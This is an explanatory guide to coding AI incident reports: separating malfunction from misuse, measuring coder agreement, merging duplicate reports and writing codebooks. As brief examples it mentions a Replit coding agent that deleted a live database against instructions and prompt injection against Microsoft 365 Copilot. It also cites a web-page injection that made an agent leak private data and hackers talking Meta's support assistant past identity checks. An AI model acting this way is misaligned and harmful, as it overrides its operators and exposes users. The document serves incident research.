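# Coding AI incidents and evaluation failures reliably: agreement between coders, malfunction versus misuse, and zero counts

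## What it means to code an AI incident report

AI incident coding means sorting written reports of harm from AI systems into categories by written rules. Researchers and regulators use it to turn thousands of reports into counts, such as how many incidents involved a chatbot, injured someone, began with a faulty system, or began with a person using a system wrongly. A malfunction is harm that arises because a system, used for its intended purpose, errs or fails to perform. Misuse is using a system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose, whether or not the system works as designed. The intended purpose is what the provider presents the system as being for, which can take some effort to determine.

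A crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 fits either description. George McGee was driving a Tesla and using Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and holds speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and looked for it. According to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025), the car went through flashing lights, a stop sign and a T-intersection at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

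One careful reader would code this as misuse. Tesla warns drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and McGee was speeding and doing neither. Tesla's lawyer argued that the dropped phone was the only cause left, because McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. Another careful reader would code it as a malfunction. Autopilot did not prevent the collision, and it stayed on even though McGee had stopped paying attention. He testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake. Both readers could cite the fact that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for small roads like that one. The first could conclude that McGee used it in the wrong place, and the second that Tesla should have stopped him from switching it on there.

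The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). In September 2026, the victims' side told an appeals court that defects in the vehicle led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Two months later, Tesla told the same court that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

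The label matters because it suggests who should act. Readers may presume that misuse is for drivers and the people who license and police them to address, and that a malfunction requires Tesla to change the car, but this is only a presumption. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Autopilot crashes in general and wrote in its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), that they involved "foreseeable misuse". Yet the remedy was a recall by Tesla of every model equipped with Autopilot, because NHTSA had traced the misuse to weak controls on driver attention. Someone who saw only a count of those crashes under "misuse" would probably expect a campaign aimed at drivers.

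### Where the reports come from

Most of the material comes from three public collections. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), human editors attach news articles, court filings and other documents to a numbered record of a single event. The editors do not decide who is telling the truth. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs them to record public allegations of harm or near harm, and warns that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a defect. AIID incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). Human curators also maintain the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, and its scope extends to controversies and to automation more broadly.

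The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), differs in using software to find events. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* names Event Registry as its data supplier, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software also writes the monitor's explanations. Its entry on the Key Largo crash, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026), attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and use", which does not resolve the disagreement between the two readers.

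Researchers who pool the three collections therefore get data that comes mostly from the automated one. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. After removing duplicates and news clusters that described no harm, they had 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, excluded the monitor because no person reviews its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Both choices are defensible, but they gave the two teams different sets of events to categorize.

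Nearly all of this comes from journalism. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes all three datasets as incidents reported in the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the firms involved had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents the researchers could match to securities filings. News coverage favours sudden, dramatic events described in English, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains this bias in detail.

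When a coder has to find a cause, the style of the material is as much of a problem as its coverage. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combines AIAAIC entries with records from public databases of software vulnerabilities. It notes that the vulnerability records, which consist of advisories and patch notes, read like engineering documents, while the AIAAIC entries read like news summaries. A news summary usually establishes who was harmed and what the company said about it, but seldom what the software did.

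Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident databases depend on public or volunteered information. The databases therefore usually lack the sensitive material that would show why an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by acting on other software) failed, such as its activity logs or written reasoning. In one of their examples, a customer support agent gives generic advice because a limit on the number of requests has blocked it from looking up the customer's order history. A journalist who heard about the bad advice would need the log to discover the blocked request. Even investigators with legal powers can lack evidence. Insufficient data was one of NHTSA's four reasons for setting aside 489 of the 956 Autopilot crashes it analysed.

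### What a coder does

A coder is the person or language model that assigns the categories, and a codebook is the document that defines the categories and the rules for choosing between them. The first decision is whether an event belongs in the count at all. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an event that results in actual harm is an AI incident, and a potentially harmful one is an AI hazard. The full definition of an incident, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reproduce, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

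- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The definition of an incident covers both use and malfunction, so the Key Largo crash qualifies whichever reader is right. A coder can therefore be certain that an event was an incident without knowing whether it arose from use or malfunction.

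The databases do not all define an incident the same way. Atherton and McGregor count some near misses as incidents, such as when a bank employee stops the victim of a cloned-voice scam just before they transfer money. If nobody was harmed, that would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, who was harmed and how, and what had gone wrong. They drafted a codebook from earlier classifications and revised it as they read. Two of them trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest independently, meeting from time to time to discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

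Independent coding makes it possible to measure inter-coder reliability, the degree to which coders working separately assign the same categories to the same reports. High reliability does not guarantee validity, the degree to which the assigned categories are correct. For example, Atherton and McGregor illustrate system failure with the kind of case in which a lawyer files a brief citing court decisions that an AI drafting tool invented. If two coders both felt that the lawyer ought to have checked the citations and entered "misuse", they would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong under the guide's definitions, and adding a third coder who felt the same way would not correct the label.

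Coders can agree because they lack the same facts, just as they can because they share an instinct. Two coders who had read only that a distracted driver ran a stop sign in Key Largo might well both have labeled the crash only as misuse. Tesla repeatedly denied having certain data from the crash until the plaintiffs' forensic expert found it. If the jury was right to put part of the blame on the car, both coders missed a cause, and comparing their labels would not have revealed it.

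The two properties therefore need separate checks. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models as coders and compared their labels with each other, which tests reliability. They also compared one model's labels with a human coder's, which is better evidence but still measures agreement and depends on the human's judgement. The study also matched some incidents to companies' earlier risk warnings. To check the substance of these matches, two coders read a sample of 94 pairs and judged that in 89 the warning described the harm that had occurred.

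### Schemes for sorting causes

Coders usually base their categories on existing general schemes. Some of these, such as the harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sort incidents by the damage done. Three others deal with causes and were designed for different uses.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from dozens of published frameworks, includes a causal taxonomy. As Li and colleagues summarise it, a coder records which entity brought about the risk (a human, an AI or something else), whether that entity acted intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The taxonomy was built to organise possible risks, but the MIT AI Incident Tracker now applies it to AIID records of actual events. It separates attacks from accidents well but helps less with the Key Largo crash. The risk there arose after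 deployment and nobody intended a crash, but coders must still settle the original dispute over whether the man who looked away or the system that failed to stop caused it.

Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need codes for the likely cause of a failure. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy links a system's purpose and technology to the technical cause of its failure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats uncertainty about causes as unavoidable when the evidence is public and incomplete, and the taxonomy allows for this by having coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the Key Largo car, a coder could enter a fault in obstacle detection as "potential" without having seen the logs. The labels require technical judgement, and by 2024 coders had applied them to only 188 of the more than 750 incidents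 then in the database.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, has the broader purpose of giving governments an overview of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. It divides these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning harms from the wide adoption of AI, such as effects on employment. These categories work well for a survey but are awkward for labelling single events, because malicious use is narrower than misuse. McGee was careless, not malicious, so a coder with only these three categories would probably put his crash under malfunctions. The malfunction count would then include every accident in which a user was merely negligent.

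The meaning of "misuse" also varies between documents. Atherton and McGregor apply it to people who intentionally use AI to cause or facilitate harm, which would exclude McGee, while NHTSA applied it to inattentive drivers, which would include him. The counts under "misuse" in two tables can therefore cover different kinds of incidents.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions cause real friction, but they see little problem in having many taxonomies, since each answers different questions and a database can host several. The AIID does so on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. That seems right as long as nobody compares totals across taxonomies, because the choice of taxonomy can decide the result. For example, Li and colleagues started with a list of engineering failures but found many incidents that arose from how people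 had used the system. They added categories for these and found that use-related causes accounted for most of the incidents. This was their main finding, and they could not have reached it with the original list.

The same difficulty arises in testing, before a system reaches the public. An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its tasks and tools, runs it and grades the result. When a run fails, the fault may lie with the model or with the harness, which may have supplied a broken tool or graded a correct answer as wrong. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the code connecting the model to its tools never passes it all the error messages. Someone who reads only the final score, like someone who reads only the news story about Key Largo, knows that the outcome was bad but has little evidence of whether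 the tool was broken or somebody used it wrongly.

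## Deciding what to count and writing the codebook

Before a coder classifies the Key Largo crash as malfunction or misuse, other people have already decided that the crash belongs in the collection, that the verdict and the appeal are part of the same event, and whether an event can have more than one cause. These decisions affect the final count. Teams usually work in this order: they screen the reports, group those about the same event, fix the counting unit and define the fields. They then test the codebook on a sample, revise it and freeze it.

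### Screening the reports

Many reports about AI risk describe no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such reports in the AIID's review queue, which built up during the database's first two years. One was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone. Another covered research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine learning system, a weakness nobody had exploited. The editors created a second category, the "issue", to keep these reports searchable without counting them as incidents.

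The AI system must also have played a part in the harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which sets out the Georgetown harm framework, requires that the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour. It excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. It includes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, because the car's AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

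Rules about which incidents to include can largely determine a result before anyone codes a cause. In Allmendinger and colleagues' Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), 43% of the 9,001 incidents fall under "malicious actors and misuse", a category that includes deepfake scams and intimate deepfakes. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a catalogue of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents, and the catalogue excludes deepfakes. A low share of misuse in the registry would therefore be poor evidence that people seldom misuse AI.

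When there are thousands of reports, researchers often use software to screen them first. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, began with 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Three language models voted on each report and kept 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of those as real safety failures. Reviewing only the reports that the models kept removes false alarms, but it cannot recover genuine failures that the models rejected. To estimate how many failures were missed, a team has to read a random sample of the rejected reports.

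### Grouping reports into events

According to Hoffmann and Frase, the AIID held more than 2,500 reports on about 540 incidents in June 2023, or nearly five reports per incident. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to attach a later lawsuit or regulator's notice to the original incident. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, editors record one incident with two reports.

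DISC needed a procedure that would work across three databases with overlapping contents. Allmendinger and colleagues set it out in six steps:

1. Software joins records that share an AIID number or the web address of an article.
2. A language model reads the summary of each OECD event that the human-edited databases do not cover. It keeps the event only if harm occurred and an AI system was part of how it came about.
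3. Software forms clusters of records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries use similar words. The similarity score gives rare words more weight and runs from 0 to 1, and 0.2 is enough to put two records in the same cluster.
4. A language model divides each cluster into groups, one per incident.
5. Step 4 may never merge two records from the human-edited databases. Those pairs get a separate check if their similarity reaches 0.3, and so do groups that an earlier split may have cut in two. When the model judges a pair to be the same incident, two further runs decide without seeing the first verdict, and the majority wins.
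6. The incident takes the identifier of its human-edited record or, if it has none, of its earliest record.

The low threshold in step 3 lets through many possible matches, and the later steps remove most of the wrong ones. Step 4 requires the model to keep records separate when a match is uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This reasoning is sound, though limited. Anyone can find and merge a duplicate later, but two crashes wrongly merged into one record share one set of labels and count as one.

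Duplicates also distort the counts somewhat, and probably unevenly, because they are most likely for events that stay in the news for years. The Key Largo verdict came six years after the crash, so an automated record dated to the verdict would fall far outside the 45-day window. Unless that record shared an article with an older one, the crash could be counted twice. The rule suits a searchable collection, but anyone calculating percentages from it should check a sample for duplicates first.

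The registry is small enough for a person to check every possible duplicate. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs with the same identifiers, sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, or similar titles. One curator reviewed each proposed match, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The curators also set aside 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a supporting source, and excluded them from all statistics. They published which candidates went into each record, so outsiders can reverse merges they disagree with.

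### Fixing the counting unit

A codebook needs to define how much a single incident can cover. In DISC, one harmful event or one continuous episode is one incident. In the registry, a malware campaign gets a single record however many files it infected. A security weakness and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of whether anyone was harmed. Percentages from the registry are therefore percentages of records, and a single record may cover one victim or thousands.

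Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors more latitude, letting them keep one record for a whole campaign and another for a single event within it if each is useful on its own. This helps people searching for either, but an analyst who counts both records will count some of the same harm twice.

Whether coders count events or articles can change the results. Suppose there were ten events, four misuse and six malfunctions. One misuse event, a deepfake of a famous singer, drew 30 articles. The other three drew two each, and the malfunctions drew four each. Misuse would then make up 40% of the events but 60% of the articles.

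| What the analyst counts | Misuse | Malfunction | Share of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Records, with the singer's case left as three | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Articles | 36 | 24 | 60% |

Every label is the same in all three rows. Wrongly merging events also changes the figure. If the analyst counts events but mistakes two of the malfunctions for one, the share of misuse rises to four in nine, or 44%.

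### Keeping different questions in different fields

A field is a question the coder answers about every event. A single field for "type of incident", with values such as "attack", "accident" and "research demonstration", mixes answers to different questions.

*The Agent Incident Registry* illustrates the difficulty with two events from 2025. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The curators code the first event as realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence, and the second as demonstrated. Separate fields record the AI's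 causal role and how the event came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. That percentage depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. If they had published half as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion of them causing harm, it would have been about 53%, even though almost as many people would have been harmed. Without the field for how events came to light, a reader could mistake the percentage for the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody.

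Coders also cannot substitute one field for the other. One incident was a research demonstration, but the curators coded its harm as realised because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

Extra fields take up coders' time and divide the data into smaller groups. When the curators split the records of generative systems that had acted on their own by level of autonomy and by how the event came to light, some combinations contained a single record. The field for the tools an agent could use was "unknown" for all 487 records.

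### One cause or several

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each a single primary failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm. In one incident, at a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The coders recorded a reliability failure. They noted that no person had to confirm the alert before police responded, but did not count the missing check.

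With one code per incident, the counts add up to 1,331 and the percentages to 100, so the table is easy to read. But it doesn't show how often a missing human check contributed to harm, and a school board might care more about that than about the detector's error rate.

Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several codes per incident, because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure. The consequences they counted also overlap. Of the 547 incidents, 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data and 101 breached security, which adds up to 682. Each count is a share of 547, so a pie chart of the three would be wrong.

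The registry's curators mapped records to a list of ten agent risks from the security organisation OWASP. They assigned 964 codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and put the dominant code first, so an analyst can count either the first code alone or all of them. This approach seems the best default for causes, although it takes longer and coders can disagree about which code comes first as well as which codes apply.

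Any codebook that requires a single or first code needs a rule for choosing it. Jiao and colleagues chose the most direct cause, which requires a causal judgement that a news summary may not support. Where DISC allows only one value, the coder picks the one the material centres on. This rule is easier to apply, but it makes the label depend on the journalist's emphasis.

### A quotation for every label

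In DISC, every label must come with the shortest passage that supports it, copied character for character from the record or an article. If the passage does not appear in the source, the label is void. In one incident, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The coder could quote an article showing that Amazon operated the machine. No source named the machine's maker, so the coder had to label the maker "unknown" rather than guess.

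The rule makes invented evidence easy to catch, since software can search for the quoted passage. A reader still has to check that the passage supports the label, and the claim it makes may still be false. The registry has a lighter rule that requires one quotation to establish each event, and its curators warn that this shows only that a source made the claim.

Some good labels will also fail the test. A coder may infer the cause from three paragraphs that never state it, and so have nothing short to quote. This could affect malfunctions more than misuse. An article about a voice-cloning scam usually mentions that somebody used the cloned voice to deceive the victim, whereas an article about a failed benefits system may describe only what happened to the claimants. If so, a strict quotation rule would turn a larger proportion of malfunctions than of misuses into unknowns, raising the share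 of misuse among the labelled cases.

### When no category applies

A coder can fail to find a label for three different reasons, and each needs its own code:

- **Unknown:** the sources do not address the question.
- **Unclear:** the sources address it, but they conflict or leave it unsettled.
- **None fits:** the facts are plain, and the codebook has no category for them.

More reporting might resolve a case coded "unknown", while an "unclear" case may need a better rule. Many cases under "none fits" mean that the codebook needs a new category. A single "other" code would hide which of these problems the team has. DISC avoids part of this by reserving "Other" for harms outside its list, but when the text doesn't support an answer, it uses "unknown" in some fields and "unclear" in others.

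For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not mention how any safety control performed. Anyone who treated this missing information as "no control" would wrongly conclude that 80% of the agents had no safeguards.

Marking unclear cases lets an analyst test how much they affect the results. The registry's curators flagged records in which the causal role was debatable. Of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved realised harm, or 32% without the flagged records. Depending on how the flagged records were assigned, the share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%.

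The team also needs to decide whether incidents that can't be coded stay in the denominator. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of harm to the individual child in 112 incidents. They kept these in the dataset but left them out of the count of those harms, which covers 1,219 incidents. AIID editors avoid "Unknown" tags and either enter a role the sources support, such as "scammers", or leave the field empty. That keeps searches tidy, but an empty field could mean either that the sources lacked the information or that no editor had looked for it.

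These codes do give a tired coder an easy way out of a hard case, so the codebook should state when each is allowed.

### A model codebook entry

Hoffmann and Frase advise codebook writers to define the boundaries between categories and document edge cases. The entry below does this for realised harm, combining the registry's definition with DISC's rules on allegations and quotations.

| Part of the entry | Instruction to the coder |
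|---|---|
| Field and value | Outcome: realised harm |
| Definition | A real person, organisation or other party suffered the consequence that the source describes. |
| Include | Harm that a source reports as having happened, including harm that someone alleges in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation. |
| Exclude | Harm that people only fear. Also exclude a proof of concept, even on a live product, if it affected no outside party. |
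| Clear example | A coding agent deletes a company's live database. |
| Borderline example | In a research demonstration, attacker-controlled code runs on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Code this as realised, because outsiders bore the consequence. |
| Evidence | Copy the shortest passage that names the consequence and who suffered it. |

The borderline example helps the most, because two coders could read the definition and still disagree about whether research counts. Another team could reasonably reverse the rule on allegations. Its count of realised harm would then be lower, and anyone comparing the two counts would need to know why.

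### Piloting, revising and freezing

Researchers usually take the categories in a first draft of the codebook from earlier work, then use a pilot to find where they do not fit. Jiao and colleagues started with general taxonomies of AI harm and coded a first batch. They found cases that they could not fit into those types without losing something important, so they added types such as sexualisation and over-reliance.

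A pilot can also show that the sources are not detailed enough to support a distinction. Hoffmann and Frase, drawing on a year of annotating about 100 incidents, report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about injuries or lost money. In one incident, a camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say that the referee or the fans suffered distress. The team separated tangible from intangible harms and, for its AIID codebook, stopped distinguishing actual from potential intangible harm, because the reports often lacked the detail to tell them apart.

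Al Hasan and Biswas trained their coders in stages. The first author drafted categories from earlier research, then coded 118 reports, adding to the draft as new problems appeared. Two more coders practised together on 100 reports, using the draft. They then independently coded sets of 30 and 39 reports, and the main coding began only after their labels closely matched the first author's. Separate test sets matter because coders who have discussed a report tend to agree on it afterwards, even if the codebook is unclear.

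The three coders kept looking for new kinds of failure during the main coding. At the end they merged related codes, so that infinite loops and memory leaks both became "resource exhaustion". Merging codes late is safe because software can relabel the old cases, but a category added late will be undercounted in the reports already coded unless someone rereads them.

Freezing the codebook before the main coding avoids this. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote theirs beforehand and released it with the data, in a form that others can give to a language model to repeat the coding. The data also need a fixed date. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of their AIID export, because merging two names for the same company can change the totals without any new incident. Their guide was revised on October 1, 2026, and does not require editors to update every older record to match.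 A change in AIID labels around that date could therefore come from the new guide, and an analyst would have to recode some older records under the current rules to find out.

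## Rules for deciding between malfunction and misuse

A codebook also needs a rule for deciding between malfunction and misuse, the question that divided the two readers of the Key Largo crash. Coders can ask whether the system worked as designed, whether people used it for its intended purpose, whether somebody meant harm, or who or what acted last. All four tests are reasonable, but they often give different answers. If a codebook doesn't define "malfunction" and "misuse", each coder has to pick a test, and two careful coders may pick different ones.

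### Four tests and four answers

An engineer would probably start by asking whether the system worked as designed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes software that Starbucks introduced to match staff shifts to predicted store traffic. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. The software had not broken, so a coder who relied on the engineer's test and had only two labels would have to enter "misuse", even though Starbucks had used the software for its intended purpose.

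Under the purpose test, an incident is misuse if people used the system for something other than what its provider offers it for. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. If Copilot then misread the CVs and automatically rejected good applicants, the incident would still count as misuse, even though the software made errors and nobody meant any harm.

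Under a test of intent, making a fake nude image of a classmate with a "nudify" app is misuse. But the app's maker offers it for producing such images, so the user is using it for its intended purpose.

Coders could also ask who or what acted last before the harm. Hoffmann describes how the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled visas on the basis of those results. People made all the final decisions, so coders using this rule would attribute the mistake to them, even though the software was obviously unreliable.

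The table gives the label that each test would produce if coders had only two to choose from.

| Case | Did it work as designed? | Did people use it for its purpose? | Did someone mean harm? | Who or what acted last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks shift software | Misuse | Malfunction | Malfunction | Depends on whether managers approved the shifts |
| Copilot screening CVs | Malfunction | Misuse | Malfunction | Malfunction |
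| Nudify app | Misuse | Malfunction | Misuse | Misuse |
| English test | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Misuse |

In each of the four cases, at least two of the tests give different results. The Starbucks software and the nudify app also fit neither definition, because both worked and people used them as their makers intended.

Asking who acted last seems to be the weakest test for identifying causes. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's incident as the end of a chain of causes. In one of their examples, an agent reads malicious text on a web page and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The agent's mistake comes last, but it happened because the developer had not checked inputs well enough and because the agent could visit a hostile page. The developer could fix the first problem, and blocking such pages would help with the second. A coder who recorded only the agent's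 mistake would miss both of these earlier causes.

### Finding the intended purpose

Purpose is usually the easiest of these things to check from public sources, because providers publish it. Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as what the provider means the system to be used for, which covers the setting and the conditions in which people are supposed to use it. Coders can look for it in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name or trademark.

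The definition helpfully includes sales materials. Otherwise a company could advertise a use and then disclaim it in the small print, and its customers' ordinary behaviour would count as misuse. However, the definition doesn't settle which document prevails when the advertising and the instructions conflict. A sensible rule would be to quote both and code the purpose as "unclear".

Providers still strongly influence the label. If a company forbids every risky use in its terms, more of the resulting harm will be classed as misuse, while none will be if the company openly sells a tool for harassment. This is a good reason not to read a misuse label as a finding that the provider did nothing wrong.

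Coders also need to know whose intended purpose counts. According to CEE Legal Matters, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes a provider under the Act. The company that screened CVs with Copilot could therefore count as the provider of a recruitment system that it used as intended. The codebook can avoid this problem by defining the intended purpose as the one the original provider published before the incident.

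Whether a system worked depends partly on its purpose. Article 3(18) defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. In the hypothetical case, Copilot read the CVs badly, but Microsoft had never offered it for that job. Coders need a standard to judge the system against, and the most practical one is what the provider says the system does, including any safeguards it advertises.

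### Why coders should not judge foreseeability

Article 3(13) of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Not watching the road while the car steers itself seems a clear example, and NHTSA described such behaviour in similar words.

Allmendinger and colleagues took both terms from the Act when they wrote the DISC codebook, but they instruct coders not to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, on the grounds that this is a legal question. Foreseeability is also hard to judge in practice, because a coder would need to know what the provider knew about its users before the incident, which news reports seldom cover, and because any misuse looks more foreseeable once it has happened. Two coders could agree on all the facts of the Key Largo crash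 and still disagree about what Tesla should have expected of its drivers.

Foreseeability does matter for legal duties, though. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers the duty of providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Its definition of malfunction includes a system's failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation, "for its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse", but it excludes incidents that result from users' wrong and unexpected use. A case that DISC's coders label as misuse could therefore be a malfunction that the provider has to report. A regulator that removed all misuse cases from DISC before estimating how many reports to expect would probably get too low a number.

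The codebook can leave this judgement to lawyers and still collect the facts they would need, such as whether the provider had warned against the use and whether similar incidents had already happened.

### How DISC codes purpose

DISC's coders first state, in one clause, what the provider presents as the system's purpose. If possible, they quote a passage that attributes this purpose to the provider. They then consider the use that led to the harm, ignoring whether the system worked, and choose one of three values.

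| Value | When the coder chooses it |
|---|---|
| Within purpose | Someone used the system for what it is evidently for. This includes harm from its errors, bias or design. |
| Misuse | Someone used the system in a way that does not accord with its purpose, even if it worked as designed. |
| Unclear | The material does not show how anyone used the system. |

For misuse, the coder also records who misused the system. The choices are the deployer (the organisation using the system under its own authority), a user, or a third party, such as an attacker or fraudster acting on or through the system.

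Two incidents in DISC illustrate these rules. In November 2024, a graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework, and it told him to die. He was using the chatbot for an ordinary purpose, so the harm falls within purpose, regardless of how Gemini behaved. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, then took over the accounts. Meta had deployed the assistant to help people with their own accounts, so under the rules this is misuse by a third party, even though the assistant let the hackers bypass its identity checks.

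DISC's "within purpose" label is therefore much broader than malfunction. It covers the threat from Gemini, but also the Starbucks schedules and the nudify app, where nothing went wrong with the software. An analyst can't count malfunctions just by counting the cases with that label.

Coders must not copy a system's purpose from the incident databases, because in misuse cases the databases often record the misuser's goal instead. If an entry gave "fraud" as the purpose of a voice-cloning tool, a coder who copied it would conclude that the fraudster had used the tool as intended. The lists of deployers can cause a similar error. The AIID lists the Instagram hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so a coder who relied on this could record the attack as misuse by the deployer.

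Coders may choose "unclear" when the material doesn't show how anyone used the system, but never because nobody stated its purpose. This rule leaves fewer cases unresolved but requires some guessing. DISC's general rules forbid coders to infer a value from general knowledge, yet here they have to decide what a system is "evidently" for. That is easy enough for a car or a chatbot, but much harder for a deepfake made with an unknown tool, which could have been a general image generator or an app built to make deepfakes.

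### DISC's order for close calls

Another DISC field records the risk type, which is the kind of risk that led to the harm. Coders choose one of the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. When two types seem to fit, they apply six rules in this order:

1. **Who drove the harm.** If a person deliberately used AI to harm, the incident belongs under malicious actors and misuse. If the system failed or misbehaved on its own, it belongs under misinformation or under system safety, failures and limitations.
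2. **The target.** Harm aimed at specific victims is fraud or targeted manipulation. Harm aimed at a population or at public opinion is disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale.
3. **Data or system.** Exposed personal data is a privacy risk. An attack on the AI system itself is a security risk, even if data leaked as a result.
4. **Information or action.** Wrong information that misled someone is false or misleading information. A wrong action, such as a robot's or a car's, is a lack of capability or robustness.
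5. **Bias or accuracy.** Biased decisions are discrimination. Measurably lower accuracy for one group is unequal performance.
6. **Fabricated political media.** A fake that a campaign, state or other named political group produced or spread is influence at scale. A single fake with no identified actor is false or misleading information.

The order in which coders ask the questions can change how they classify an incident. Suppose someone sends a company's staff a recording in their chief executive's cloned voice to trick them into paying a false invoice. If coders started with information or action, they could file this under false information, because wrong information misled the staff. If they start with who drove the harm, they file it under malicious actors and misuse, then code it as fraud under the rule about targets.

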